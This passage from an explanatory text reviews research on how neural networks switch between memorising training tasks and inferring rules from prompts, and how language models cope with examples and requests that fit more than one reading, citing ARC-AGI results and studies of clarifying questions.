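A network can therefore use a prompt in at least two ways, by matching it to tasks from training or by working out the rule from the prompt. Park, Lubana and colleagues (2024), in *Competition Dynamics Shape Algorithmic Phases of In-Context Learning*, studied how training moves a network between the two. They trained a two-layer transformer on sequences from a pool of between 4 and 2,048 Markov chains, in which the probability of the next symbol depends only on the current one.

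A weighted mixture of four strategies reproduced the transformer's predictions almost exactly. Two of the strategies match the prompt to training chains, and the other two rely on counts from the prompt alone. Within each pair, one strategy uses how often each symbol occurs and the other uses which symbol tends to follow which. With 64 training chains, the transformer came to rely on counts of which symbol follows which in the prompt, the best strategy for new chains. After about 1,000 training steps, it slowly went back to matching training chains, which gives a lower loss on those chains. Its predictions on new chains then got worse.

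*The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (Singh, Chan and colleagues, 2023) had reported the same rise and fall with images of handwritten characters. Each prompt contained eight labelled images and one unlabelled image. Three of the eight showed the same character as the unlabelled image, so the network could copy their label. Each character also kept its label throughout training, so the network could memorise the labels instead. To tell the two strategies apart, the researchers gave the characters random labels of 0 or 1 in the test prompts, where only copying works. Accuracy on this test rose and later fell while the training loss kept improving. An earlier study with the same settings had missed the decline because it stopped after 500,000 steps, before accuracy peaked.

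This is the opposite of what happened in the grammar task, where long training often led networks to the more general rule. In both cases, an in-distribution test does not detect the change.

*Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues, 2025) used a two-layer network to explain why copying appears at all if another strategy later replaces it. The network ended up with a hybrid strategy. It remembered which label belonged to a character, but could produce that label only if it appeared somewhere in the prompt. Copying and the hybrid strategy used nearly the same second layer, and the switch between them took place in the first layer.

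The shared layer helped copying to develop. On data that only copying could solve, a new network learned very slowly, but it learned quickly when the researchers gave it the second layer of a network that had ended up with the hybrid strategy. So the hybrid strategy first helps copying to form and then displaces it.

Several changes to the data or the network shift the balance:

| Change | Strategy it favours | Found by |
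|---|---|---|
| More tasks in the training pool | Working from the prompt | Raventós and colleagues, Park and colleagues |
| A network four times as wide | Matching training tasks | Park and colleagues |
| A penalty on large weights | Working from the prompt | Raventós and colleagues, Singh and colleagues, 2023 |
| The same image as example and question | Working from the prompt | Singh and colleagues, 2025 |

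The wider network in the second row needed 16 times as many chains before it relied on counts of which symbol follows which, probably because it had more capacity to memorise. The last change makes copying easier but not necessary. With this change, copying showed no sign of fading, even in a 12-layer network.

### What decides the winner

Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, explain these shifts as a trade-off between fit and simplicity. They treat the network's output as an average of a memorising predictor, which assumes that the task comes from the training pool, and a generalising predictor, which does not. The logarithm of the odds in favour of the memorising predictor is

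$$\eta=\gamma N^{1-\alpha}\,\Delta L-C$$

where $N$ is the number of training steps, $\Delta L$ is how much lower the memorising predictor's loss is, and $C$ is a penalty for its greater complexity. The constants $\gamma$ and $\alpha$ describe how quickly evidence builds up during training.

The table shows the weight of the memorising predictor as training proceeds, using the invented values $\alpha=0.5$, $\gamma\Delta L=0.1$ and $C=10$, which give $\eta=0.1\sqrt N-10$.

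| Training steps | $\eta$ | Weight of the memorising predictor |
|---|---|---|
| 2,500 | −5 | 0.7% |
| 10,000 | 0 | 50% |
| 22,500 | 5 | 99.3% |

Early in training, the simplicity penalty dominates and the network generalises. Later, the better fit from memorising outweighs the penalty, and the network memorises instead. A larger pool delays this crossover because it makes memorising more complex and narrows the gap in loss. If $C$ doubled and $\gamma\Delta L$ halved, the crossover would move from 10,000 steps to 160,000. Simplicity bias favours the rule that works on new tasks here, whereas it favoured the shortcut in the cow-and-camel photographs.

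The formula closely predicted transformers' outputs on three kinds of task, with only three fitted constants per setting. On regression it accounted for 97 per cent of the variance on average. But it covers only cases where two strategies explain nearly all of the transformer's behaviour, and Wurgaft and colleagues fitted it to in-distribution prompts.

Wurgaft and colleagues' account also conflicts with the idea of a strict threshold. Raventós and colleagues found that above the threshold, more training moves a transformer steadily towards ridge regression. In a task where the network estimates the mix of balls in an urn, Wurgaft and colleagues report a slow drift back towards memorising, even with large pools. They allow that the drift could take practically forever when the two predictors nearly agree. The two accounts may therefore predict the same result for a training run of ordinary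 length, and differ mainly on whether it is safe to keep training.

All these networks were small, and the tasks were artificial. The experiments show that a network can gain or lose the ability to work from its prompt, but not how often large language models lose it.

### Examples that fit two rules

The reply to the third claim works only if the prompt contains evidence about which rule is wanted. Mueller, Webson and colleagues (2023), in *In-context Learning Generalizes, But Not Always Robustly*, removed that evidence. They gave language models eight question-formation examples that all fit both the linear and the hierarchical rule, then tested them on sentences where the two rules give different answers. They did the same with the tense task.

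Most of the models did well on sentences like the examples, but their accuracy on other sentences varied widely, and size did not explain the differences. Models trained on a lot of code usually did better, and the 34-billion-parameter CodeLlama beat the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 on questions. That version of CodeLlama had also been trained to follow instructions, so code may not be the whole reason.

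The eight examples fit both rules equally well, so a model's preference for the hierarchical rule must come from its earlier training on text full of correctly formed questions. The errors also suggest that earlier training shaped the models' choices. Models that moved the wrong auxiliary usually moved the positive one, such as "has" rather than "hasn't", wherever it stood. The examples contradicted this rule, since half of their verbs were negative. Mueller and colleagues suggest that models favour the positive form because it is more common in text. If so, a strong habit from training can override contrary examples, at least in these models.

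They also used HANS, the test on which the copies of BERT differed so much. The models saw eight ordinary sentence pairs as examples and then had to say whether one sentence follows from another. The table gives accuracy, in per cent, on the HANS pairs where the answer is no but word-matching shortcuts give yes. In the second column, the examples included a written analysis of the sentences, and the model had to write one too.

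| Model | Answer only | Analysis first |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 (text-davinci-002) | 91 | 57 |
| GPT-3.5 (code-davinci-002) | 81 | 59 |
| CodeLlama | 69 | 79 |
| Llama 2 | 68 | 51 |
| GPT-4 | 64 | 58 |

Writing an analysis lowered accuracy on these pairs for eight of the ten models tested, but it usually helped on pairs where the answer is yes. A developer who looked only at ordinary examples could therefore have adopted a prompt that made the model rely more on the shortcut. These models date from 2023 or earlier, so their scores are weak evidence of how current models would do.

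### Inferring a rule from a few grids

Newer models are far better at finding a rule when the examples do determine it. In ARC-AGI-2, each task shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must work out how the first grid in each pair turns into the second, then apply the same change to a new grid. ARC Prize, the organisation that runs the test, reported a score of 3.0 per cent for OpenAI's o3 in May 2025 and 92.5 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol in July 2026.

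The best entry in the 2025 public competition scored 24 per cent at $0.20 per task, according to ARC Prize. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026), in *ARC Prize 2025*, say the main development of that year was the refinement loop, in which a system repeatedly improves a program for one task. A high score can therefore come from searching through candidate rules and checking each against the examples, as well as from a single pass through a network.

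The rise is strong evidence against the view that a trained model can use only the rules its developers foresaw. It is much weaker evidence about how models handle ambiguity. If a task's examples fitted both a colour rule and a shape rule, as the orchard photographs did, a good designer would add an example that fits only one. Only the intended grid counts as correct. A solver can hedge somewhat by submitting two answers, but it earns nothing for pointing out that both rules fit. So even a perfect score would not show that a model notices when examples fit more than one rule.

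ARC-AGI-3, a newer test from the same organisation, comes closer to this. It consists of small games without instructions, so the player has to find out the rules and goal by acting. GPT-5.5 scored 0.43 per cent and Opus 4.7 scored 0.18 per cent. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* describes models that mistook a game for one from their training data, and models that held on to a wrong idea or dropped a correct one. Sometimes a model completed a level without learning how the game worked.

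Those failures did not last long. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from September 2026, reports that GPT-6 Astra turned unfamiliar games into compact sets of logical rules and used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96 per cent of levels. But a player with two theories about a game can try an action and see which theory fits the result, while a model that has only a user's ambiguous request has to ask the user.

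### When the request stays open

A model facing two readings of a request can answer one, answer both or ask which the user meant. The best choice depends on how bad a mistake would be. If the likelier reading has probability $p$ and a wrong answer has a loss of 1, answering with that reading has an expected loss of $1-p$, and asking is better when its loss is lower than that. With rules A and B from the start of this section, the expected loss from answering is 0.25 after one example and 0.10 after two. If asking has a loss of 0.15, the model should ask after one example and answer after two.

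Answering both readings works well when the answers are short. If someone asks for the time in Georgia, a model can give the time in both Tbilisi and Atlanta. But a model asked to delete "the old files" cannot safely act on both readings, and asking which files the user means is much less trouble than losing the wrong ones.

This requires the model to recognise that there are two readings. In 2023, Liu, Wu and colleagues tested this with AmbiEnt, a collection of 1,645 examples with various kinds of ambiguity. When GPT-4 wrote out the different meanings, human judges accepted only 32 per cent of its attempts, compared with 90 per cent of the disambiguations in the collection.

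Choosing a useful question is a separate skill. In *QuestBench* (2025), Li, Kim and Wang gave models problems with one missing fact and asked them to pick, from a list, the question that would supply it. The best models did well on school mathematics but were right only 40 to 50 per cent of the time on logic and planning. Some models could solve a problem when given all the facts but still failed to pick the right question when one was missing.

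In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) split complete instructions into pieces and had a simulated user reveal them one message at a time. The models' performance fell by an average of 39 per cent across six kinds of task. They often guessed the missing details, gave a full answer too early and then relied on it even as later messages supplied those details. When all the pieces arrived in a single message, the models did nearly as well as with the original instructions.

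The models in both 2025 studies are more than a year old, and newer ones may ask better questions or recover more easily from a wrong guess. Still, the single-message result shows that, with the same weights, the models could follow the right reading when they had the whole context from the start, but often failed to switch to it after committing to another. These are separate abilities, and a high score on complete instructions can hide a weakness in the second.
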